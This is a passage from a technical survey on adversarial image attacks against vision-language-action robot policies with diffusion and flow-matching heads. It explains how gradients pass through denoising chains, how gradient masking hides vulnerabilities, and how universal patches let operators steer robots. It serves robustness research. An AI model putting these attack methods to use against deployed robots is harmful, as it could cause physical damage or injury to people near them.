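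Newer tokenizers will need their own attacks. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several that learn their tokens with a neural network instead of using fixed waves or intervals, and proposes a measure of whether neighbouring tokens decode to neighbouring movements. The more a tokenizer preserves this order, the less harm a small token error does, and the easier it is to define a weighted average like UADA's. The decoder in a learned tokenizer is also a neural network, so an attacker could in principle pass a probability-weighted mixture of tokens through it and obtain a gradient for the whole movement.

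Attack objectives tied to OpenVLA's intervals were still used in late 2026. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence against UADA, UMA, UPA and TMA only on OpenVLA, because these attacks cannot be applied directly to the continuous chunks that π0 generates by flow matching.

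## How gradients pass through a diffusion or flow-matching head

With a denoising head, an attacker who has the weights can differentiate the whole calculation from camera image to final movement, because every operation is smooth and no argmax blocks the gradient. But the gradient has to pass back through 10, 20 or even 100 rounds of denoising, so it may shrink, grow or take a lot of compute.

### The equations of the two heads

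In the equations below, *x* is the camera image and *A* is a chunk of actions. The instruction is also an input to every calculation, but the equations omit it because the attacks in this section don't change it.

A diffusion head learns to recognise noise. During training, the developers add random noise ε of strength *k* to a demonstrated chunk, and the network ε_θ predicts that noise from the noisy chunk, the picture and *k*. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over demonstrations, strengths and noise draws:

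$$L_{noise} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(A^k, x, k) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) brought this method to robots that act on camera pictures. When the robot runs, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha_k\big(A^k - \gamma_k\,\epsilon_\theta(A^k, x, k) + z_k\big)$$

The fixed numbers α and γ set the size of the correction, and *z* is a small amount of fresh noise. After the last step, the robot receives $A^0$. Ghosh and colleagues use this rule in Octo, where *x* is an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the picture and the instruction. The basic procedure is called DDPM. A common shortcut, DDIM, skips most of the steps and usually leaves out the fresh noise.

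Flow matching draws a straight line from the noise to the demonstrated chunk:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad \frac{dA^\tau}{d\tau} = A - \epsilon$$

At τ = 0 the chunk is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the velocity *A* − ε from a point on the line:

$$L_{flow} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, x, \tau) - (A - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

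When the robot runs, the policy follows the predicted velocity in *K* equal steps, a method called Euler integration:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(A_k, x, k/K), \qquad A_0 = \epsilon$$

Papers differ on the sign of the target velocity. *π0* prints it as ε − *A*, but its update rule adds the velocity while moving from noise to action, which works only with *A* − ε. *FlowHijack* (2026) and *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) both give *A* − ε. The LeRobot software library runs time in the opposite direction, with noise at *t* = 1, the action at *t* = 0, and a target of noise minus action, as *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes. Either convention produces the same movements if used consistently. But an attacker who wants to disturb the first step has to aim at τ = 0 in one and *t* = 1 in the other, and code that mixes them up would attack the end of the chain instead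 of its start.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

The picture influences the noisy chunk $A_{k+1}$ in two ways. It enters the velocity at step *k* directly, and it has already altered $A_k$ through the earlier steps. Writing $v_k$ for the velocity at step *k*, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dA_{k+1}}{dx} = \Big(I + \tfrac{1}{K}\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial A_k}\Big)\frac{dA_k}{dx} + \tfrac{1}{K}\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x}$$

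Here *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix ∂*v*/∂*A*, called a Jacobian, records how strongly each number in the velocity responds to each number in the noisy chunk. The starting noise does not depend on the picture, so $dA_0/dx$ is zero, and applying the rule *K* times yields

$$\frac{dA_K}{dx} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\prod_{j=k+1}^{K-1}\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{K}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial A_j}\Big)\right]\tfrac{1}{K}\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x}$$

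with the factors for later steps on the left of the product. Each term is the picture's direct influence at one step, multiplied by the response of every later step. The term for the last step has no such factors.

The gradient through a diffusion head is a sum of the same form. Each later step contributes a factor of $\alpha_j(I - \gamma_j\,\partial\epsilon_j/\partial A_j)$, and the picture's direct influence at step *k* is $-\alpha_k\gamma_k\,\partial\epsilon_k/\partial x$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the noise predicted at that step. If the attacker holds the random draws fixed while differentiating, the fresh noise contributes nothing to the gradient because it does not depend on the picture.

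In both Octo and π0, the picture reaches all the steps through the same stored numbers *c*: the embedding in Octo, and the main network's stored results, called "keys and values", in π0. The direct influence therefore splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}$$

The second part is identical for every *k*, so an attacker can sum the contributions of all the steps at *c* and pass the total back through the large main network once.

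### When the chain shrinks or amplifies a disturbance

Whether an early disturbance persists depends on the Jacobians. Two examples, each with a scalar action and an ideally trained velocity field, show how much the results can differ.

Suppose that for a given picture, every demonstrator made the same movement μ. The ideal velocity then points straight at μ and covers the remaining distance in the remaining time:

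$$v = \frac{\mu - A}{1-\tau}$$

With ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, the factor for step *j* is (9 − *j*)/(10 − *j*). It is 8/9 at step 1, 1/2 at step 8 and zero at step 9. The last step sets the action to exactly μ, whatever the noisy action was before, so it removes any earlier error.

That would protect the robot only if an attacker could manipulate just the first nine steps, but the same picture feeds all ten. If the manipulated picture moves μ by 0.3, the last step alone moves the action by 0.3, and the gradient of the final action with respect to the picture equals the gradient of μ. In this case, an attacker gets the same gradient through the denoising chain as through a regression head that outputs μ directly.

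Now suppose that half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at 1. The ideal velocity becomes

$$v = \frac{m - A}{1-\tau}, \qquad m = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tau A}{(1-\tau)^2}\Big)$$

where *m* is the average of the two movements, weighted by how well each explains the current noisy action. Starting values of −0.05 and 0.05 are 0.1 apart. Over the first four steps the gap shrinks to 0.07, but then it grows, and the two runs end at −1 and 1. The gap has become 20 times its original size. Starting values of 1 and 1.1 are also 0.1 apart, yet both runs end at 1. The same head removes a disturbance for some starting noises and magnifies it for others.

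Tae and Lee saw a similar pattern in π0, where a disturbance introduced only at the first step shrank and then regrew about threefold. Two competing movements are one possible cause, but their experiment did not test for this.

Researchers have seen this amplification when training flow policies by reinforcement learning. In *SAC Flow*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the Euler rule has the same form as a recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights repeatedly and is known for vanishing and exploding gradients. In their experiments, the gradient of an ordinary flow policy grew sharply as it passed back through only four steps. Its size stayed nearly constant when they added a gate to the velocity network to limit each update, or replaced the network with a transformer design.

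The gradients in these experiments updated the weights of small policies during training, whereas an attacker differentiates a trained policy with respect to an input image. The experiments therefore do not measure π0's image gradient, but both gradients involve the same kind of product of Jacobians.

Exploding gradients harm projected gradient descent less than they harm training, because its update uses only the sign of the gradient. Their size matters more for a universal patch, because the attacker adds up gradients from many images before taking the sign, and a few very large ones can outweigh the rest.

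### What full backpropagation costs

To compute a gradient, the attacker's program needs the intermediate results of the forward calculation. A simple implementation stores them for every denoising step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that, for a 2-gigabyte image generator, tracking five denoising steps takes up to 25 gigabytes.

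Checkpointing avoids most of this memory use by storing only the noisy output of each step and recalculating the rest during the backward pass. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) found that this makes memory use almost independent of the number of steps while roughly doubling the computation. The version in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also stores the random noise of each step, so that the recalculation follows the same path. With a similar method, *DiffAttack* (2023) differentiated through 1,000 steps, whereas an earlier attack that stored everything could not handle 30.

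The difficulty of computing full gradients has distorted robustness tests before. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) notes that earlier researchers, who used denoising to clean manipulated images before classification, avoided the full gradient because it required too much memory. They tested their defences with approximate gradients or with attacks that used no gradient. Such tests can make a defence look strong because they don't use the exact gradient.

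In robot policies, the exact gradient takes much less compute. Octo's denoising network is small, with layers only 256 units wide. *π0* reports that on a consumer graphics card, the model's image encoders take 14 milliseconds, the main network's pass over the picture and instruction takes 32, and all ten passes through the action expert take 27 in total. A query with ten steps therefore takes 73 milliseconds, and one with a single step would take about 49.

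If the attacker's code stores the main network's results as the robot's does, the gradient calculation should scale similarly. Differentiating through ten steps would then take about one and a half times as much computation as differentiating through one, so Tae and Lee's claim that a one-step attack cuts computation by a factor of *K* fits the action expert's share of the work better than the whole. Differentiating through many steps takes far more computation when the entire network runs at every step. For a model of that kind with 50 steps, *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) puts the computation at about 50 times that of ordinary training.

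An attacker can also pass the gradient back through only the last few denoising steps. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) uses this method to improve ten-step flow policies. On a simulated transport task, a gradient through the last step alone raised success from 13% to 57%. However, the original policy already reached 52 to 54% when it used only two or three denoising steps, so the gradient may account for little of the improvement. In an attack, the shortened gradient omits the picture's influence through the earlier steps. This makes no difference in the example with a single correct movement, but it can matter a lot when an early disturbance determines which of two correct movements the policy produces.

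### Where the attacker can put the loss

An attacker can reuse the training loss. Let *A*\* be a good action for the picture, taken from a recording or from the policy's own undisturbed output. For a diffusion head, the attacker picks a random noise strength *k*, adds noise of that strength to *A*\*, and looks for a change δ that makes the network's prediction as wrong as possible:

$$L_{noise}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(A^{*k}, x+\delta, k) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

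The flow-matching version uses the velocity in the same way. Each update needs one pass through the denoising network, so there is no chain of Jacobians.

For the endpoint loss, the clean and the attacked run start from the same noise:

$$L_{end}(\delta) = \lVert A_K(x+\delta, \epsilon) - A_K(x, \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

It requires the full sum over steps.

For the velocity loss, the attacker chooses a set of steps *S*:

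$$L_{vel}(\delta) = \sum_{k\in S}\lVert v_\theta(A'_k, x+\delta, k/K) - v_\theta(A_k, x, k/K)\rVert^2$$

Here $A'_k$ is the noisy chunk in the attacked run. The attacker has to run steps 0 to 5 before attacking step 6, but can attack step 0 immediately, where both runs start from the same noise.

The training loss and the velocity loss can both be large while the robot's movement barely changes. Suppose an attack adds 1 to the velocity at five of ten steps and subtracts 1 at the other five, and later steps pass these errors on unchanged. The average squared velocity error is 1, but the errors cancel and the final action does not change. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* also distinguishes the velocity error that training measures from the error of the integrated action.

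Another limitation of the training loss is that it evaluates the network only on noisy versions of a correct action. In a successful attack, the first bad step moves the noisy chunk away from those versions, and the loss doesn't measure how the network behaves from there. A loss with this limitation can still be good enough for an attack, as the plain cross-entropy attack on OpenVLA showed.

### What the first flow-matching step reveals

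The velocity loss has a simple meaning at the first step. The following derivation assumes that the velocity field reaches the lowest possible training loss.

The prediction that minimises a squared error is the average of the target, given everything the network can see. The ideal velocity is therefore

$$v^*(A^\tau, x, \tau) = \mathbb{E}[A - \epsilon \mid A^\tau, x]$$

At τ = 0, the noisy chunk is just ε. The network sees the noise exactly, and the noise contains no information about the demonstrated action. The expression becomes

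$$v^*(\epsilon, x, 0) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid x] - \epsilon$$

Now subtract the velocity for the clean picture from the velocity for the attacked one, using the same ε in both:

$$v^*(\epsilon, x+\delta, 0) - v^*(\epsilon, x, 0) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid x+\delta] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid x]$$

The noise cancels. What remains is the shift in the average action, which is also what an attacker would measure on a regression head trained with squared error. (OpenVLA-OFT minimises the absolute error, so its ideal output is the median of each number instead.)

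Suppose the demonstrators moved 0.2 or 0.4 equally often, averaging 0.3, and an attacked picture shifts the network's predicted average to −0.1. If the starting noise is −1.1, the first velocity is 1.4 for the clean picture and 1.0 for the attacked one. If the noise is 0.7, the velocities are −0.4 and −0.8. The attack lowers the velocity by 0.4 in both cases. After the first of ten steps from −1.1, the noisy action is −0.96 with the clean picture and −1.00 with the attacked one, a gap of only 0.04. The picture also affects the other nine steps, so the final gap depends on them.

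An ideal flow-matching head therefore gives an attacker as direct a gradient at its first step as a regression head does. *π0* likewise describes the network's task at high noise levels as learning the average action for an observation. The paper suggests this is harder for robots than for image generation, because a camera picture narrows down the right action much more than a caption narrows down an image. Its training procedure therefore samples noisy steps more often.

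Nobody demonstrates actions for manipulated pictures, so "the average action" for such a picture is only whatever the network computes. In a real network, the difference may also vary with the noise. The average can also hide a dangerous change. In the obstacle example, the clean actions, −1 and 1, average to 0. If an attack made the robot drive straight at the obstacle every time, its actions would also average to 0, so the first-step loss would be zero.

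The result does not carry over directly to diffusion heads, because they predict the noise. At the highest noise strength, the input is almost entirely noise, so the best prediction is close to the input whatever the picture shows. If the noisy chunk still contains 5% of the action, the same shift of 0.4 in the average changes the ideal prediction by only about 0.02. An attacker who uses the noise-prediction loss therefore gains little from the first step and needs intermediate noise strengths as well.

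### DP-Attacker

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) introduced DP-Attacker, the first attack designed for diffusion policies, which drew the noise strength at random. The paper tested it on the publicly released models from *Diffusion Policy*, which are much smaller than today's VLA policies and take no written instruction. Each model learned one of six simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (PushT), sorting a can, lifting a block, placing a square nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, or assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it.

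All the attacks were white-box. In the whole-image version, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker either recomputed the change at every query, using 50 updates, or used the training data to prepare one fixed change and added it to every image. An untargeted attack maximised the noise-prediction error for a good action. A targeted attack replaced the good action with a bad one, with every number at its maximum, and minimised the error so that the network treated the bad action as correct.

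The table gives results for the transformer versions of the models, over 50 runs each. The numbers are success rates, except for PushT, where they are the average share of the target that the block covered.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Fixed, untargeted | Fixed, targeted | Recomputed, untargeted | Recomputed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 75% | 66% | 39% | 46% | 19% | 10% |
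| Can | 92% | 88% | 10% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Lift | 100% | 100% | 80% | 94% | 62% | 2% |
| Square nut | 92% | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the hammer and tool-hanging tasks, the recomputed attacks lowered success from 86% to 0%. Random noise of the same strength had little effect on any task, so the damage came from the optimization.

The patch results are weak evidence for the value of optimizing a patch, because random noise sometimes lowered success nearly as much. Chen and colleagues computed a patch covering about 5% of the picture and placed it at random positions on the simulated table. On the tool-hanging task, it lowered the transformer model's success from 86% to 2%, but a patch of random noise lowered it to 12%. The optimized patch did much more than random noise only on the can task, where the two network designs succeeded 16% and 44% of the time, compared with 90% and 94% with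 a random patch. In the other cases, it lowered success by at most 20 points more than random noise did, and one of the two lifting models never failed with the optimized patch.

Chen and colleagues also compared their one-step loss with the endpoint loss on the lifting task, using the same number of updates for each. The times are per query.

| Loss | Time | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted |
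|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, full DDPM chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Endpoint, 8-step DDIM chain | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
| Noise prediction, one step | 1 to 2 s | 62% | 2% |

The one-step loss gave a faster and stronger attack. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness of sampling weakens the endpoint loss. The endpoint gradient was still useful, though. Random noise left success at 100%, while the targeted endpoint attack cut it to 52% through the full chain and 24% through the short one. If the chain had destroyed the gradient, the attack should have done no better than random noise.

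The comparison covers only one task, and the attacks may not have reached their full strength. In a separate test of the one-step untargeted attack, the robot's task success fell from 94% with ten updates to 80% with 20 and 66% with 50, with no sign of levelling off. The simulated robot could wait during each query, but even 1 to 2 seconds per query would be too slow for many real robots.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly works on the image encoder, because it changed the encoder's output much more than random noise did. But the image affects these models only through the encoder, so any successful attack on the image has to change that output. The measurement is consistent with a fragile encoder, but also with a head that is too sensitive to modest changes in its input.

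### A takeover through the full chain

Two years later, *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reported a successful attack through the complete chain on a larger scale, using universal patches that push a robot in a chosen direction. The loss was the average of the final action along one axis, and its gradient passed back through every DDIM or Euler step, then through the image encoder to the patch. There were four patches per task, one for each direction. Each patch took 500 updates, or about ten minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

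A human operator then steered the robot by switching between the patches, which the attack software inserted into the camera stream. Yin and colleagues tested this on pushing a T-shaped block, flying a simulated delivery drone, navigating a simulated room and driving a real wheeled robot. The operators reached a destination of their choice in all 40 trials on each task.

The operators could correct a patch's errors as they went, so the perfect score overstates how reliable the patches were. On separate test images, the patches moved the action in the intended direction in 66% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the denoising method, compared with 50% by chance. The patches were large, covering a quarter of the image, and the policies were small and had no language model.

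The strongest evidence about the gradient comes from a block-pushing test in which Yin and colleagues varied the number of DDIM steps used during patch optimization. On average, the patches moved the action by 52 pixels when computed through one step, 140 through three steps, and 152 through 20 steps. If Jacobian products had made the gradient useless over longer chains, the patches should have become weaker. The test stops at 20 steps, which is long enough to cover Octo's diffusion head and the ten steps of π0, but it did not use networks as large as theirs. Policies that used 100-step DDPM sampling were also vulnerable, but Yin and colleagues computed those patches through a shorter DDIM chain.

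## Random sampling and hidden gradients

Chen and colleagues suspected that random sampling had weakened their endpoint attack on diffusion policies. If so, a denoising head could look robust because the attacker's gradient is noisy, even if harmful images are common. Researchers who attack image classifiers encountered this problem years earlier, and many of their methods for detecting and avoiding it also work on robot policies.

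### Three causes of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The paper describes three causes of useless gradients: shattering, randomness and long chains of calculation.

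A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the calculation includes a step that cannot be differentiated. The argmax in a token head is such a step, which makes token heads the clearest case of gradient masking in robot policies. Athalye and colleagues get around the problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real calculation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Gao and colleagues attacked OpenVLA's weights in this way, using the probability-weighted average of the interval values as the approximation.

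Software can also remove the gradient of a head that is mathematically smooth. Programs that run a trained policy usually switch off gradient tracking to save memory, so an attacker who reuses one gets no gradient with respect to the input image. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, guarded against this by logging the gradient at every update of their attack on π0.5, and no component was zero. This check rules out a missing gradient, but the gradient could still be misleading.

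Stochastic gradients come from random numbers the system draws at run time. The attacker knows their distribution but not the next draw, so a gradient computed for one draw can point in the wrong direction for another. π0 draws its starting noise this way, and Octo also draws extra noise during denoising. Regression heads and token heads that always pick the most probable token don't draw random numbers.

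Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of calculation, such as repeated denoising. The chains in robot policies are fairly short, and Yin and colleagues' patches became stronger when computed through more steps. Gao and colleagues rebuilt their attack on π0's weights for 2, 5, 10 and 20 denoising steps, and their best objective made the robot fail at every setting. A weaker objective moved the action about half as far at 20 steps as at five or fewer. Each setting had only 12 episodes, but the results show no sign that a chain of this length hides the gradient from a good attack.

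### When the actions form one cluster

Randomness does not always interfere with the gradient. Suppose the demonstrated actions for a scene form one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. At time τ, the noisy actions have mean τμ and standard deviation

$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\tau^2 s^2 + (1-\tau)^2}$$

An ideal flow keeps each action the same number of standard deviations from the mean all the way through. At τ = 0 the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so a starting value ε lies ε standard deviations from the mean. At τ = 1 it has become

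$$A = \mu(x) + s\,\epsilon$$

If the picture affects only μ, the gradient of *A* with respect to the picture equals the gradient of μ for any noise draw, as in the case where every demonstrator made the same movement. If the picture also affects *s*, the gradient has an extra term proportional to ε, which averages to zero over many draws.

The noise returns if the attacker compares actions from different draws. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and the attack has so far moved μ by 0.05. If the clean and attacked runs use the same ε, their actions differ by exactly 0.05, but with separate draws the difference also includes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.28.

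The gradient of the squared difference is proportional to the difference, so it points the wrong way whenever the random amount makes the difference negative. With separate draws, it points the right way only 57% of the time. The attacker would have to average about 128 independent pairs to raise that to 98%, whereas a single shared draw gives the right direction every time.

### When the noise picks between two clusters

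The noise matters more in the earlier obstacle example, where half the demonstrators went left and half went right. Here the left group's movements are centered on −1 and the right group's on 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The paths of an exact flow in one dimension cannot cross, so the lowest starting values end in the left cluster and the highest in the right, with the boundary at ε = 0. An attack that raises the right cluster's share from 50% to 90% moves the boundary to −1.28, because 10% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall below that value.

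| Starting noise | Share of draws | Clean picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.28 | 10% | left | left |
| −1.28 to 0 | 40% | left | right |
| above 0 | 50% | right | right |

When the clean and attacked actions are generated from the same random draw, the attacker sees the action change in 40% of cases. If the draws are separate, the two actions land in different clusters half the time, but so do two clean actions. The average squared difference is therefore almost the same with and without the attack, so trying to maximise it gives the attacker almost no useful gradient.

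Even with shared draws, most gradients carry little information about the clusters' shares. A tiny increase in the right cluster's share moves the boundary slightly, and only draws very near the boundary switch sides. If *p* is the right cluster's share, the average action is 2*p* − 1, so its slope with respect to *p* is 2. A draw that lands in the middle of a cluster has a slope of only about 0.13. Draws that land between the clusters, more than three standard deviations from either centre, make up about one in 740 but account for 85% of the average slope. An attacker who averages 20 draws will get none of these 97% of the time.

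The small slope in the typical draw still has the right sign here. But if changing the picture can also move the centre of a cluster, the gradient will point mostly towards doing that. Random noise therefore does little to hide an attack that shifts a movement, although it does much more to hide one that makes the policy choose a different movement.

The attacker can recover the hidden effect by measuring the first velocity instead of the endpoint. As derived in the previous section, the first velocity of an ideal flow-matching head reveals the average action for every draw. In this example the average goes from 0 to 0.8, so a loss on that velocity has the full slope of 2 each time. The harmful pictures already existed, but the endpoint loss gave a poor gradient towards them.

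The harm from such a switch depends on the task. If both routes are safe, the robot still succeeds. But if the actions in the right-hand cluster led to a failed grasp, the same attack would raise the failure rate from 50% to 90%.

### Averaging over noise draws

The standard remedy for stochastic gradients is to average them, which Athalye and colleagues call Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For *N* draws of the noise, the attacker uses

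$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L(\delta,\epsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\delta L(\delta,\epsilon_i)$$

The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Extra draws take less computation on π0 than on a network that must run in full each time, because only the action expert has to run again. Based on the running times in *π0*, 20 draws would take about eight times as long as one.

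Gao and colleagues averaged over two or three random draws on the flow-matching policies, using the same draws for the clean and altered policies. A few fixed draws give a steady gradient, but an attack optimized on them may work poorly on others. The attacker has to test it on new draws, which happens automatically when the robot runs.

### The zero-gradient trap

Sharing a draw creates a problem of its own. With *J* for the derivative of the final action with respect to the picture, the gradient of the endpoint loss is

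$$\nabla_\delta L_{end} = 2\,J^{\top}\big(A_K(x+\delta,\epsilon) - A_K(x,\epsilon)\big)$$

If an attacker starts from the clean picture, δ = 0 and the two actions are identical. The bracket is then zero, and so is the gradient, however sensitive the policy is. Projected gradient descent uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the picture unchanged. Every later update does the same, so the attack fails even after a thousand updates.

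For instance, if the action rises by 3 for each unit of δ, the loss is 9δ² and its slope is 18δ, which is 0 at the clean picture and 0.018 at δ = 0.001. The update uses only the sign of the slope, so even a slope this small is enough to start the search. The attacker can therefore avoid the zero slope by starting with a small random change to the picture. The attacker can also push the action in a fixed direction, which gives a gradient from the first update whenever the picture affects the action in that direction.

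Gao and colleagues attacked π0's weights with 1,000 bit flips, using squared deviation from the clean action as the objective for choosing them. The robot still succeeded in 76.7% of episodes, compared with 70% without an attack. They attribute the attack's failure to the zero gradient at the starting point. When they used a fixed direction as the objective instead, far fewer flips reduced success to 0%.

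The zero gradient at the clean image would also stop the same attack on a regression head, so it is not caused by denoising. A velocity loss has the same problem when the attack starts from the clean image. Cross-entropy on a token head has zero gradient only if the policy is already certain of the correct token. A study that attacked OpenVLA with cross-entropy and π0 with squared deviation could therefore find a large gap between the heads that came entirely from the choice of loss.

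Chen and colleagues' results on the lifting task fit this pattern. Through the full chain, only the targeted version of their endpoint attack did any damage, and that version starts with a nonzero distance to reduce. Sampling noise could also explain the difference.

### How much the starting noise matters

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly the final action depends on the starting noise. They moved the noise by 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0 in a random direction, with 24 trials for each distance, and divided the change in the action by the change in the noise. The ratio ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.04 to 0.22 for π0.5.

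In the one-cluster model, this ratio is the standard deviation *s*, and the value of 0.2 in the example above lies within both ranges. Noise of that size is enough to spoil a comparison between separate draws, but using the same draw for both sides of the comparison removes it. The smaller values for π0.5 suggest that noise hides less from an attacker on that model than on π0.

The ratios also suggest that widely separated clusters were uncommon in the tested scenes. In the obstacle example, moving the noise by 1.0 makes about a third of draws switch sides, which alone would produce an average ratio of 0.7. This comparison is rough because the noise for a whole chunk has hundreds of dimensions, and moving it in a random direction may barely change the component that decides between clusters.

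A low ratio does not mean that the head protects the robot against manipulated pictures. The starting noise enters once, at the beginning, whereas the picture acts at every step. Suppose the chain shrinks differences at a steady rate, so that a difference in the starting noise ends at a fraction ρ of its original size. A constant disturbance of the velocity then keeps a larger fraction of the effect it would have without shrinkage:

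$$\frac{1-\rho}{-\ln\rho}$$

This comes to 46–64% for π0's ratios and 30–52% for π0.5's. So even a chain that shrinks a difference in noise to 4% of its size would let through 30% of a persistent disturbance. Gao and colleagues derive the same factor for disturbances in the weights. Their derivation assumes steady shrinkage, which they did not verify, and they call their sensitivity figures descriptive only.

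### The precedent of diffusion-based purification

Image researchers have already debated whether denoising protects a network. In diffusion-based purification, a defender adds random noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result, hoping that this also removes the attacker's changes.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced DiffPure, the best-known version. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, DiffPure classified 70.64% of attacked images correctly (its robust accuracy) when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The attack averaged over 20 draws and used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient instead of storing the whole chain.

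The adjoint method is exact in theory, but its numerical errors can ruin the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran projected gradient descent on DiffPure, again averaging over 20 draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients computed directly through a shortened version of the chain. The defence was the same in both tests, so the 27.54-point difference came from a bad adjoint gradient. *ADBM* (2024) later used full gradients with many draws and updates, and reported 45.83%.

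Another purification method, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's tests. The earlier figure came from a BPDA attack that treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation suits simple filters, but diffusion models change even clean images considerably.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found further errors in the code earlier attackers had used. In one case, rounding made the program call the network at slightly different diffusion times when running the chain than when computing the gradient. The paper also questioned testing each attacked image with a single random run. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the tests changed.

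| Source | Gradient and test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | direct gradients, shortened chain | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | full gradients, many draws and updates | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | corrected gradients, majority vote of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | corrected gradients, all ten runs must be correct | 17.19% |
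| Kassis and colleagues | smooth changes to the image, majority vote of 128 runs | 3.13% |

The rows differ in what they measure. Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05% with a single run per image and only ten updates, which is close to the 2023 result, so the stricter count accounts for much of the fall to 17.19%. Their gradients also contributed, since an earlier team's gradients left 36.91% under the same strict count. In the last row, the smooth changes had to leave the image looking similar to the original but could exceed 8/255.

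### What the noise itself contributed

After these corrections, researchers still disagreed about how much protection the randomness provides. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* had tested a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. π0 also adds no fresh noise during denoising, while Octo does, like the paper's original sampler.

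Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the effects of random draws and image changes separately. When they varied the draws for one clean image, the purified images spread over a radius of about 3.3. When they fixed the draws and varied the image within a radius of about 1, the purified images stayed within 0.24. They count this compression of differences to about a quarter of their size as genuine robustness. They treat the protection that comes from changing the draws as gradient masking that averaging cannot remove, and cite a test in which fixing the draws reduced robust accuracy to 16.8%.

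Whether the second effect counts as masking depends on the attacker. An attacker who cannot learn the next draw fails more often on a single attempt, but an episode allows many attempts. An episode of 200 steps with a new query every five steps uses 40 draws. If a manipulated picture produces a dangerous movement in 10% of draws, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one such movement is 98.5%. On average, though, only four of the 40 chunks would be bad, which may do no harm if the robot can recover from isolated errors.

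A purifier starts its chain from the attacked image plus noise, so the chain compresses the attacker's change. This compression would not help a robot policy in the same way, because the policy's chain starts from pure noise and compresses differences in that noise instead.

MimicDiffusion, a later purification method, is closer to a robot policy because it generates the cleaned image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. MimicDiffusion reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. The guidance is a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software leaves out by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote and to 2.73% when every run had to be correct. Robot policies feed the image directly into the network, so their gradients don't need second derivatives, but the case shows that denoising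 from pure noise gives little protection on its own.

Averaging over draws may also have a weakness. *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, argues that different draws can require different changes to the image. Suppose half the draws fail when the attacker's change is near −1 and the other half when it is near 1. Following the average gradient may lead to 0, where no draw fails, although a change near either value would make half of them fail. The paper proves that averaging does worse than attacking one group alone if the two best changes are far enough apart. Its attack looks for the largest group of draws that share a weakness and gives the rest less weight.

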